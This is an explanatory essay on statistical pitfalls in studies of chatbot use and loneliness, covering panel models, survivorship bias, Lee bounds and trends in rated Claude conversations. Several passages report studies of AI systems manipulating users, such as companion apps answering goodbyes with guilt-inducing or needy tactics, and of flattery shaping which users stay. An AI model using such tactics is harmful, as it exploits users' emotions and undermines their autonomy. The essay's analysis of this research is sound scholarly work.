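### Separating a person's usual level from passing changes

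Suppose Maya and Tom both rate their loneliness at 6 out of 10 in January. Maya's usual level is 4, but she has just moved to a new city. Tom's usual level is 8, but he has had a good month. By May, both are back near their usual levels. Tom uses a chatbot more than Maya does because he is usually lonelier. An analyst who matches them on their January scores will find that the heavier user became lonelier, even though chatbot use didn't affect either person's loneliness.

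The resulting error can be large. Suppose that chatting and loneliness never affect each other. Half the variation in each comes from people's usual levels and half from passing ups and downs, and the usual levels have a correlation of 0.6. In any single wave, loneliness and chatting will then have a correlation of 0.3, and loneliness in January will have a correlation of 0.5 with loneliness in May. With both variables measured in standard deviations, each cross-lagged coefficient is

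(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.15 / 0.91 ≈ 0.16

In a sample of 1,000 people this would be highly significant, and an analyst would report that chatting and loneliness feed each other.

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, used simulations to show how stable differences between people produce such spurious results. They proposed the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which splits each score into three parts:

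score = group average in that wave + person's usual distance from the average + deviation in that wave

It then runs the two regressions on the deviations alone. The coefficient *c* now shows whether a person who chats more than usual is later lonelier than usual. This relationship can differ completely from the one found by comparing people with each other. In Usami's example, people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks, but a bout of intense exercise can bring one on. Researchers need at least three waves for the random-intercept model, because with two scores per person they can't tell the usual level from the deviations.

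The correction often changes the result. In *Beyond access*, a study of depression among older adults in China, people who persistently used digital technology in fewer ways were also persistently more depressed (correlation of magnitude 0.56). But a change in a person's use did not predict a later change in their depression (coefficient −0.01, 95% CI −0.11 to 0.10).

*The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* shows most clearly how often the plain model misleads. The paper applied the model to randomly selected pairs of variables from a large panel study, limited to pairs with a correlation between 0.20 and 0.70 in a single wave. It found a significant "causal effect" in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research. A significant cross-lagged coefficient from this model is therefore close to worthless as evidence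 of causation, since one would expect it for almost any two correlated variables.

Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, uses simulations to argue against the plain model. A reply, *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, defends adjusting for measured characteristics as a reasonable alternative to random intercepts in many settings. That defence works best when researchers know which stable differences are important and have measured them well. It is hard to be confident of this for chatbot use, which people took up recently and for many different reasons.

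### The gap between waves

An effect can fade before the next survey. If using a chatbot makes someone lonelier and half of the effect wears off each month, a sixteenth of it is left after four months. A panel surveyed every four months would probably miss the effect, even if the person felt it strongly at the time.

The two effects may also work at different speeds. A lonely person can open an app the same evening, but it may take months of chatting before friends stop calling. Survey waves four months apart would detect the slow effect of chatting on friendships and largely miss the quick effect of loneliness on chatting, while waves a day apart would do the reverse. If an analyst compares the two coefficients to see which effect is stronger, the difference may only reflect the time between waves.

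Quick effects appear within a single wave, as a correlation between this month's loneliness and this month's chatting, but the order of events is then unknown again. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, note that models usually cannot identify same-wave and lagged effects together, so researchers have to decide beforehand which one to estimate.

### Events that raise both

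A random intercept removes the influence of a stable trait if the trait's effect stays constant during the study, but it doesn't remove the influence of a passing event. Rohrer and Murayama use parties as an example. A party makes people talkative that day, and seeing old friends may keep them happy for several days. Talkativeness today will then predict happiness tomorrow, even after adjusting for happiness today, although the party caused both.

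A break-up could similarly make chatting appear to lead to loneliness. Suppose someone's partner leaves in March. By the April survey they are chatting with a bot every night, but they feel only slightly isolated because friends are supporting them. By August the friends are around less and the person feels more isolated. The chatting increased before the isolation did, and by more than the April isolation score would explain, so a cross-lagged model will show chatting "predicting" isolation. Adjusting for the break-up would solve this, but only if the survey asked about it.

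### A year of surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) is the panel study of isolation and chatbot use mentioned earlier. The researchers surveyed adults four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. Their average age was 40, and 979 completed all four surveys.

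In each wave, participants said how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as getting advice on life decisions or having regular social conversations. Between 26% and 30% reported any such use. The researchers measured loneliness with both a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and a broader measure of social connection, and the results differed between the two.

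| Measure of loneliness | Did it predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more of it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Single question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of (low) social connection | Yes | No significant link |

Reverse causation therefore has more consistent support, since both measures of loneliness predicted later chatbot use. The evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier comes from one question. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

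Dunn explains the discrepancy in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She argues that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so she would expect chatbots to change a feeling such as isolation before they change a person's whole self-image. This is plausible, since four months is a short time in a friendship. If she is right, the broader measure could start to show harm in a longer study.

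A less interesting explanation is that single questions are noisy. In a hypothetical example, people's true isolation never changes during the study and has a correlation of 0.3 with chatbot use, which has no effect on it. If 60% of the variation in answers to the single question is real and the rest is noise, adjusting for the January answer removes only part of the true difference in isolation between heavy and light users. The plain model will then give a coefficient of about 0.10 for chatbot use, compared with about 0.03 for a broader measure that is 90% real. The larger false effect is more likely to be statistically significant, so noise could help explain why only the single question showed a link in the right-hand column of the table. A random intercept would remove the error in this example because true isolation is constant, but it would not remove all of it if true isolation rose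 and fell during the year.

The table also isn't enough to conclude that chatbots affect isolation but not connection. One result can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the two effects are about the same size. Showing that the effects differ would require testing the difference directly.

Folk and Dunn asked about major events, including break-ups, moves, new relationships and becoming a parent. People who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, and none of the other events predicted more chatbot use either. This counts against the idea that break-ups lead people to use chatbots more, though not decisively. Someone might chat every night for three weeks after a break-up and stop well before the next survey. Most lists of major life events would also leave out a falling-out with a close friend or a miserable period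 at work.

Other panel studies are inconclusive. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* studied Chinese vocational students over three waves. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely at the next wave, by about 0.9 points on the loneliness scale for each standard deviation of support, but they also became more anxious about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. Feeling supported by a chatbot is different from using one often, and people in a good mood may rate everything more favorably.

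Zhang and colleagues studied Character.AI users over twelve months. After adjusting for starting well-being and later use, they found no significant direct link between how intensely people used chatbots at the start and their well-being a year later (−0.03). They did find an indirect link, also of −0.03: intense users tended to remain intense users, and intense use at the second survey went with lower well-being at that survey. The first step runs forward in time, but the second is a correlation within one survey. Their finding that heavier users spent less time with other people in person has the same limitation, since the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being together. The same result could appear if unhappy people had stopped seeing their friends and talked to a chatbot instead. With only two surveys, the researchers also couldn't separate people's usual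 levels from passing changes.

### Starting to use a companion in a crisis

Reverse causation is a particular problem in studies of new users, because people may start using a companion chatbot when their distress is near its worst. If so, they would probably improve even without it.

In the following example, a person's distress is usually 3 out of 10. It jumps to 8 after a bereavement, and a month later they install a companion app that has no effect on them.

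| | Months 2 to 12 before | Last month before | Month 1 after | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Months 5 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

One person's distress fell steadily from the day they installed the app until it was back to normal. A researcher who compares the last month before installation with the twelfth month after it will find that distress fell from 8 to 3, and may credit the app. Another researcher who uses the same data to compare the whole year before with the whole year after will find that average distress rose from 3.4 to 3.8, and may blame the app. If the person had installed the app earlier, while distress was still climbing from 5 to 8, even a comparison of the months just before and after installation would make the app look harmful.

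Regression to the mean makes some improvement likely even without a dramatic event. If average distress is 4 and scores a month apart have a correlation of 0.6, people who score 8 this month will average about 4 + 0.6 × (8 − 4) = 6.4 next month. If people start using an app when they score 8, it will seem to reduce their distress by about 1.6 points even if it has no effect.

Some evidence suggests that people take up AI companions in bad times. Guingrich and Graziano cite a 35% rise in the user base of Replika, a popular companion app, during the COVID pandemic. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users of companion apps. Many had started during a period of loneliness or remote work, or when other support felt out of reach. One man whose partner had died chose a celebrity character who reminded him of her. But others started out of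 curiosity or because friends did, and interviews with 18 volunteers from online groups can't show how common each reason is.

### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect of companion apps from Reddit posts. They collected 47,923 posts by 10,643 people from the main Replika forum, from January 2023 to February 2025. They classed 3,451 authors as active users because they had written phrases such as "my Replika". They used the day of each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the start date, and gathered everything the person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after it.

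They compared these people with three other groups:

- people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini
- people who posted in forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant
- people who posted in general forums about films or cute animals, and not about AI

The third group had no natural start date, so the researchers gave each member a placebo date from among the days that person had posted. They drew these dates to match the distribution of the Replika users' start dates over time, which guards against mistaking a Reddit-wide change in mood for an effect of Replika.

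The groups differed to begin with, so the researchers tried to correct for this with propensity score matching. They estimated each person's probability of being a Replika user (the propensity score) from how much they posted, which words they used and how often their earlier posts suggested depression, loneliness or other problems. They then sorted people into 100 bands by score and compared Replika users only with people in the same band. After they dropped extreme scores and sparsely filled bands, 70 bands and 1,984 of the 3,451 Replika users remained. The results therefore provide little information about the other 43%, who may include the people least like ordinary Reddit users.

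Finally, they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Automatic classifiers estimated what share of each person's posts suggested a given problem. The table shows how many percentage points more that share rose among Replika users than in each comparison group.

| Posts suggesting | Compared with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with general Reddit users |
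|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Stress | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |

Posts expressing loneliness were more common among Replika users by about five in every thousand. Yuan and colleagues also report this as a relative difference of 63% to 106%, depending on the comparison group, which sounds much more alarming because few posts express loneliness in the first place. Replika users also came to write more about other people and relationships, so not all the changes were for the worse.

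### What the Reddit comparison assumes

People can start using Replika before they first post in a forum about it. One post paraphrased in the study describes a year of companionship with a chatbot called Angel. If someone started using Replika six months before their first post, half of their "before" year already includes any effect of the app. If that effect is a lasting rise of one point, the "before" average is half a point too high, and the study will find only half the true effect.

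Some people may also turn to a forum because they are in trouble, or because the app has changed, as it did with a contested update in early 2023. A placebo date, by contrast, is an ordinary day on which someone wrote about a film. By construction, everyone's first post in a Replika forum comes after their "before" year. If Replika forum posts count towards the outcome, someone may seem to have become lonelier only because they found a place where people talk about loneliness.

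Matching can't correct for events that leave no trace on Reddit. Two people may have posted equally often, in similar words and with equally few signs of depression, until one of them lost a parent and installed Replika. The method uses the other person to estimate how the bereaved person would have fared without the app. Difference-in-differences removes only stable differences between the two, so it doesn't remove the effect of the bereavement, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can't fully account for outside shocks. They also compare averages over a year before and a year after, the same comparison that made a harmless app look harmful in the example above.

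Matching can itself introduce error through regression to the mean. Suppose that 4% of a typical Replika user's posts express loneliness, compared with 1% for Reddit users in general. Researchers would then match Replika users with general users who also reached 4% in the previous year. Many of those general users will have had an unusually bad year, so their average will fall back, perhaps to 2.5%, while the Replika users stay at their usual 4%. The study will then report an effect of 1.5 percentage points even though using Replika had no effect. The actual results look somewhat like this. Loneliness language barely changed among Replika users, with a mean difference of 0.03, but fell by between 0.30 and 0.47 in all three comparison groups, so most of the gap comes from the comparison groups using less lonely language. Replika could have kept its users from recovering as others did, but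 regression to the mean is at least as good an explanation.

The groups were also only moderately well matched. After matching, they still differed by up to 0.23 standard deviations on measured characteristics, just inside the researchers' limit of 0.25. Many statisticians prefer a limit of 0.1. The harmful changes appear in comparisons with three quite different groups, which strengthens the study, but the effects of a crisis that leads people to Replika would also appear in all three comparisons.

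### Trials that tell people to start or stop

Randomly assigning who gets a chatbot rules out distress as the reason they have it. But the comparison group has to go without one, and in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, everyone had a chatbot.

Guingrich and Graziano did include such a group. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. The researchers found no significant effect on social health, relationships, or loneliness (measured with a 20-item scale).

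The groups did differ in their wish for company. After one week, people in the chatbot group scored 1.95 on a five-point scale of how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company, compared with 1.46 in the word-game group. The gap was similar after two weeks but not significant after three. This could be good or bad, since someone who wants company may go out and find it or may just miss it more.

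Two further results go against common fears about companion apps. The researchers classed 31 of the 78 people who completed the chatbot condition as psychologically vulnerable, but these 31 did not report a larger impact on their social lives than the others did. Four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing.

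The trial was too small to rule out modest harm. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The analysis also left out the 28 people who dropped out, 12 from the chatbot group and 16 from the other. More importantly, the participants started using Replika because researchers paid them to, not because they were in a crisis. To study people who seek out a companion themselves, a company could recruit them as they sign up and randomly assign half to wait a few weeks.

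In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn describes a randomised study in which university students interacted with a supportive chatbot, interacted with another student, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who interacted with another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Without the journal group, any improvement among the chatbot users could have been mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

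Researchers can also randomly assign people to stop using chatbots temporarily. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and used a browser extension to block their access to AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the study period ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. General well-being and emotional state did not change significantly.

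This is better evidence than any of the panel studies that ordinary use of an assistant can make people somewhat lonelier, because participants were assigned to stop regardless of how lonely they were. The effect is also far smaller than Guingrich and Graziano could have detected, so the two trials don't contradict each other. But participants knew that they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the 14-day group completing the final survey of the study period, compared with 74% of the one-day group. One likely reason is the bonus for complying, which was $80 in the 14-day group and under $6 in the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they reweighted the data to allow for dropout, but reweighting corrects for dropout only if the characteristics they measured explain who left.

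People who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from stopping. If time spent chatting made heavy users lonely, one would expect them to benefit the most. People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because AI had become a larger part of their routines.

About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and some who gave up AI described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. An assistant could therefore reduce contact between people by giving honest and useful answers, without manipulating anyone.

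## Survivorship among retained users

The trial that paid people to give up AI assistants lost more participants from one group than from the other. Usage data also lose people, because anyone who stops using an assistant stops producing records. This can cause survivorship bias, the error of studying only those who stayed when staying depends on what happened to them.

Self-selection can bring in a disproportionate number of lonely people before they have used the assistant. Survivorship bias develops later, as people stop using it, and the assistant can cause this bias by influencing who leaves. A study could therefore recruit a representative group on day one and still have a biased sample by day ninety.

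Studying only retained users can understate or overstate the share of users harmed. Suppose an assistant harms 200 of its 1,000 users, or 20%. If 60% of the harmed users and 20% of the others leave, 80 harmed users and 640 others remain, so 11% of the remaining users are harmed. But harmed users may also be attached to the assistant. If only 10% of them leave, 180 remain alongside the 640 others, and the share is 22%.

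The size of the error depends on how the two groups' chances of staying compare:

odds of harm among stayers = odds among everyone who started × (share of harmed who stay / share of others who stay)

In the first case this gives 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.125, or one harmed user for every eight others. The total number of leavers doesn't bias the figure by itself. A company that loses 90% of its users will still get the right figure if harmed and unharmed users leave at the same rate, but one that loses only 10% will get 11% instead of 20% if all the leavers are harmed.

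Modest differences in the rates at which users leave add up over time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are harmed, and each month 30% of the remaining harmed users and 10% of the others leave. After six months, about 24 harmed users and 425 others remain, so the share of harmed users has fallen from 20% to about 5%. It would look as though people learn to handle the assistant with experience, although nobody has recovered.

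### How manipulation changes who stays

Flattery appeals to some people and irritates others. Suppose 700 of an assistant's 1,000 users are satisfied with it and 300 find it too flattering. If 200 of those 300 leave, satisfaction rises from 70% to 87.5% without anyone changing their mind. If the company then trains the next version on the remaining users' reactions, the training data will come mostly from people who like flattery or don't mind it, and the next version may flatter more.

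Experimental evidence suggests that manipulative replies can both keep people talking and make them want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat with popular companion apps and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly because of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In the final experiment, the same tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

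Users who say they intend to quit may not do so. But if some of the annoyed users do leave, average time spent will rise both because the tactic prolongs conversations and because the people it annoys are no longer in the average. A company that looks only at active users will see longer sessions and fewer complaints.

### Three months of power users

Phang and colleagues tracked power users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. For each day, they calculated the share of a person's conversations that triggered a given classifier, such as the one for pet names. They then fitted a straight line to each person's daily shares to see whether they rose or fell over time. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a minority of users had rising ones.

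The researchers calculated these slopes only for people who had used ChatGPT on at least 14 separate days, roughly the top half of about 6,000 power users. A slope based on three or four days would be mostly noise. But the filter removes anyone who talked to ChatGPT every night for ten days, became alarmed at how much they needed it, and deleted the app. It also removes people who got over a bad week and no longer needed the company. People joined the group throughout the study, so some late joiners may not have had time to reach 14 days.

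The missing half could change the result a lot. If 5% of the people analysed had clearly rising slopes, the figure for all power users could be anywhere from 2.5%, if nobody in the missing half did, to 52.5%, if everybody did. Neither extreme is likely, but the slopes of the people analysed can't narrow the range.

Even among the people analysed, the slopes don't capture withdrawal. A day without conversations has no share to calculate, so someone who goes from chatting every day to once a week can have a flat slope.

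Phang and colleagues note that their results may be biased because they began following people only after those people had become heavy users of voice mode. Anyone who disliked the voice and gave up early never entered the power-user group. If people grew attached on their way to heavy use, most of that change happened before tracking began. People also entered the group on a day of exceptional use, so if their heaviest days were also their most emotional, regression to the mean would make some later decline likely. The mostly flat or falling slopes are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT doesn't make people more attached to it.

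### The missing participants in the four-week trial

The four-week ChatGPT trial enrolled 2,539 people, but Fang and colleagues analysed only 981 of them. The other 1,558, or 61%, include people who quit and people whom the researchers excluded under their rules. The rules removed participants who:

- missed the daily task three days in a row
- averaged fewer than ten messages per session
- did little or no chatting before filling in the daily survey
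- took more than 72 hours to complete a main survey
- did not keep to text or voice as assigned

Phang and colleagues summarise the rules slightly differently, with a minimum of ten conversations over the whole study.

Several of these rules could remove people because of how the chatbot affected them. Someone whose mood collapsed or who found the conversations upsetting might miss three days in a row. If 2% of the people analysed and 8% of the missing people had come to serious harm, the rate among everyone enrolled would be 5.7%, nearly three times the rate in the analysis. The rules could also hide benefits, for example if people stopped taking part because they had become busy with friends.

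The exclusion rules also didn't affect the conditions equally. Participants assigned to a voice could still type, so someone who found the neutral voice cold and switched to text could be excluded for it. Participants assigned to text had no voice mode, so they couldn't be excluded for switching. The minimum number of messages, however, may have excluded more text users, since people who type can put several questions into one message.

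Neither research team reports dropout by condition, but the group sizes allow a partial estimate. Fang and colleagues say they divided the enrolled participants evenly among the nine conditions, which would put about 282 people in each. An average of 109 people per condition remained (39%), and the smallest group had 99 (35%), so no condition lost far more people than the average.

Two versions can have similar dropout rates and still retain different kinds of users. One version could drive away people whose loneliness was getting worse while the other drove away the same number of people who were bored. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct this, because the people who left each version may have started out equally lonely.

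Other chatbot trials have checked for differences in dropout. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a six-week trial of an exercise-coaching chatbot, 18 people dropped out. Half of them had last talked to a version without empathy, a third to the standard version and a sixth to the empathetic one. With so few people, this could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if warmth keeps people in a study. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial of persuasion and sycophancy in voice conversations, lost 29% of its participants. The paper concludes that dropout was not systematically related to condition, but its test for differences between conditions gave a p-value of 0.064, which is weak support because it is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

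Dropout matters much less when almost everyone finishes, because a small share of missing people can't shift an average very far. The second study in *Just the Facts* (2026) tested whether talking to an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories. Dropout differed significantly between conditions but was only 2.8% overall.

### Following everyone who started

The most direct remedy is to define the group at first exposure and follow all of its members, including those who leave. For example, a company could follow everyone who first received a new version in a given week and report later outcomes as a share of that whole group. This works only if the company can still measure the outcome after people leave, which it can't do from chat logs.

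In their twelve-month study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues kept people who had stopped using the app in the main analysis. They made up 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey. People who had used the app more intensely at the start were more likely to still be using it (odds ratio 1.95), so a survey of only current users would have over-represented these more intense users.

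One of their results shows how much the choice of group can matter. Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, or from 52% to 66%. Those who had quit no longer used the app for companionship, so the later figure for everyone who answered is 217 of 439, or 49%. If the leavers had started at the same 52% as the stayers, companionship use in the whole group would have fallen slightly, even though the stayers' figures alone suggest that people drift towards companionship over time.

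Following users after they leave still misses anyone who refuses to answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only 37% of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model that jointly estimates who answers and what they answer, but such models rely on assumptions about unmeasured factors, and the data can't fully test those assumptions.

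Researchers can also fill in the missing answers with an assumption. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue with Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Of the people assigned to this conversation, 32 dropped out, compared with three assigned to discuss cats and dogs with the chatbot and none assigned to read a list of facts. The researchers kept the dropouts in the analysis by assuming that their beliefs had not changed. This assumption is reasonable for someone who quit after one message, but less so for someone who left angry and more convinced than before.

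### Weighting by the chance of staying

Inverse-probability weighting uses the people who stayed to stand in for similar people who left. Each stayer gets a weight of

weight = 1 / probability of staying, given what was known about the person beforehand

Suppose 200 of 1,000 users were distressed when they signed up. 80 of them stay, along with 640 of the other 800. Each of the 80 had a 40% chance of staying and gets a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5. Each of the 640 had an 80% chance and gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The 80 now count as 200 and the 640 as 800, which restores the original mix.

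Weighting works only if stayers and leavers with the same measured characteristics would have had the same outcomes on average. Every group must also have some chance of staying, because nobody can stand in for a group that has left completely. Suppose the assistant harms 200 people who looked like everyone else at sign-up, and the harm makes 60% of them leave. All the stayers get the same weight, so the estimate remains at 11% when the true figure is 20%. Frequent measurement helps because a distress score from the week before someone leaves can reveal harm that the sign-up survey could not.

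Weighting can change a conclusion even when dropout looks fairly balanced. In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and surveyed participants again about a month later. About 86% of those who had argued with the chatbot returned, compared with 82% of the others. The chatbot group scored 3.3 points lower than the others on a 100-point scale of belief in other conspiracy theories, which was just statistically significant. After weighting, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

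### Comparing people who would stay with either version

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but the people who remain in each may differ. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to an old or a new version, then measures how dependent the remaining users feel on it. Some people would stay with either version, some only with the new one, some only with the old one and some with neither. The remaining new-version users are therefore a mix of people who would stay with either version and people who would stay only with the new one. The remaining old-version users are a mix of people who would stay with either version and people who would stay only with the old one.

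One solution is to estimate the effect only for the always-stayers, who would stay with either version:

E[Y(new) − Y(old) | would stay with either version]

Nobody can tell exactly who these people are, but a method from Lee (2005), *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, can put upper and lower bounds on the effect. Lee studied Job Corps, an American job-training programme. Researchers observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme may affect who has a job, much as a chatbot version may affect who keeps using it.

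The method assumes monotonicity, meaning that the version can affect staying in only one direction. If the new version keeps more people, everyone who stays with the old version would also have stayed with the new one, so the old-version stayers are all always-stayers. The new-version stayers include some extra people who would have left the old version. An analyst removes that number of people from the new-version group, once assuming the extras have the highest scores and once assuming they have the lowest. The two results are called Lee bounds.

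The table shows two invented cases in which a company assigns 1,000 people to each version. In both, 25% of the people who keep using the old version and 30% of those who keep using the new version feel dependent.

| | Large difference in staying | Small difference in staying |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the old version | 600, of whom 150 feel dependent | 720, of whom 180 feel dependent |
| Stay with the new version | 750, of whom 225 feel dependent | 750, of whom 225 feel dependent |
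| Extra people to remove | 150 | 30 |
| Dependent if all the extras were dependent | 75 of 600 (12.5%) | 195 of 720 (27.1%) |
| Dependent if none of the extras were | 225 of 600 (37.5%) | 225 of 720 (31.3%) |
| Effect on always-stayers | −12.5 to +12.5 points | +2.1 to +6.3 points |

A simple comparison of stayers shows a five-point rise in both cases. If retention differs only slightly between the versions, the new version must have increased dependence among always-stayers, leaving aside sampling error, but if retention differs a lot, the new version could have increased or reduced their dependence.

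Real trials show the same contrast. In the Trump experiment, Costello and colleagues had to remove 8% of the people who had discussed cats and dogs. Before this step, the chatbot lowered participants' belief in their own conspiracy theory by an estimated 9.1 points. The bounds were 7.5 and 12.0, so uneven dropout doesn't account for the effect. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, had to remove 29% of the control group when analyzing one task. The estimated effect was +0.77, but the bounds were −1.58 and +1.90.

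Researchers can often narrow the bounds by using what they knew about people beforehand, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains. The monotonicity assumption is harder to deal with. Okamoto's *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) points out that it is sometimes unclear whether this assumption holds, and proposes combining a weaker version with an assumption about how the outcomes are distributed.

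Monotonicity is probably false for flattery. A flattering version might keep 150 lonely people who would otherwise have left and drive away 150 sceptics who would otherwise have stayed. Both versions would then retain the same number of users, so an analyst who assumed monotonicity would remove nobody and report a precise effect, even though the retained groups contain different kinds of people.

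Even when monotonicity holds, the estimate for always-stayers excludes users whom a new version upsets so badly that they leave. Those may be the users a company should worry about most, so it should report the number of people who leave each version as a separate result alongside the bounds.

### Asking people who have left

To study leavers properly, a company would need to record when each person first used the assistant, which version they received and when they stopped. It would also need to separate people who chose to quit from those whose payment failed or whose employer cancelled the subscription. It would have to ask leavers the same questions about mood, relationships and dependence that it asks current users, at the same intervals after first use. An exit form that asks why people left is a poor substitute, because someone who has just quit may not yet know whether the assistant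 did them lasting harm.

If the company surveys 400 randomly chosen former users and nearly all of them answer, it can estimate a percentage for all former users to within about five points. An estimate based on 50,000 former users who chose to respond could be much further off.

Surveying former users poses a considerable privacy risk, because the company would have to keep contact details for people who wanted to end the relationship and link those details to records of distress. De Freitas and colleagues mention indefinite retention of user data as one way platforms make it harder to leave. A survey sent to someone who has just quit a companion app can also work as an invitation to come back, so it would be better for independent researchers to send it, without a link to the app.

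A company could reduce some of these risks by storing only classifier labels for the study, as Phang and colleagues did, and not the text of the conversations. It could also delete the link between labels and names on a fixed date. This would protect users, but researchers could not return to the last conversations of users who left to see what went wrong.

Phang and colleagues also think that users should be told about experiments on emotional well-being and choose whether to take part. People who agree to a follow-up after leaving may differ from those who refuse, so the results may not apply to those who refuse. But if the company asks for consent before assigning versions, the comparison between them starts out fair among those who agree.

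## Season, user mix and product changes as rival explanations of a trend

Even a company that follows every user, including those who leave, may not know why a worrying measure rose over a year. New users may differ from earlier ones, students send less homework in the summer, and the company may change its product several times. Any of these could have contributed to the rise that Sharma and colleagues found in *Who's in Charge?*, their study of disempowerment potential in conversations with Claude.

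### A year of rated conversations

The study's main sample is 1.5 million conversations from one week, 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,000 or so. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's equivalent figures for value judgements and actions are 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

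One week of data can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. It keeps rated conversations longer, so Sharma and colleagues used those to study earlier months. They sampled about 42,857 per month from October 2024 through October 2025, and 6,475 from part of November 2025, 563,612 in all.

The share of these conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. Signs of user vulnerability also rose, and by November about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability. The share with signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief reached about 1% in August, then fell part of the way back.

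Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the new models are an obvious possible cause of the rise. Sharma and colleagues argue that a release alone would have produced a more sudden jump, because the rise took several months. This argument has some force, but users may take weeks to move to a new model. If a third of them switched in each of June, July and August, an abrupt change in the assistant's behaviour would also look gradual. Measuring the trend separately for each model version would help, although people who switch early may differ from those who switch late.

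The researchers also checked whether riskier topics had become more common. The six topics with the highest rates, which include mental health and personal relationships, all grew. But the rates also rose within these topics, so their growth can't be the whole explanation. Changes in what people discuss could still explain more of the trend than this check suggests, because each topic is broad. Conversations about relationships could shift from first dates to abusive marriages and still be counted under the same topic.

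That left several explanations that Sharma and colleagues could not exclude:

- The new models behaved differently.
- Users had become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.
- More vulnerable people had started using Claude, or rating it.
- Claude made fewer basic mistakes, so people submitted fewer complaints about them and other conversations made up more of the sample.

They think people's lives probably didn't become more troubled over the year. Anthropic also says that its models have become less sycophantic with each generation. If so, the rise is probably due more to users, or to some behaviour other than flattery, than to Claude becoming more flattering.

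### Who rates a conversation

People rate only some of their conversations, and those differ from the rest. The small model that discards irrelevant material kept about 22% of 5,000 rated conversations in a test, but only 7% of the ordinary conversations from December. The two samples cover different dates, but the gap suggests that personal matters are much more common in rated conversations.

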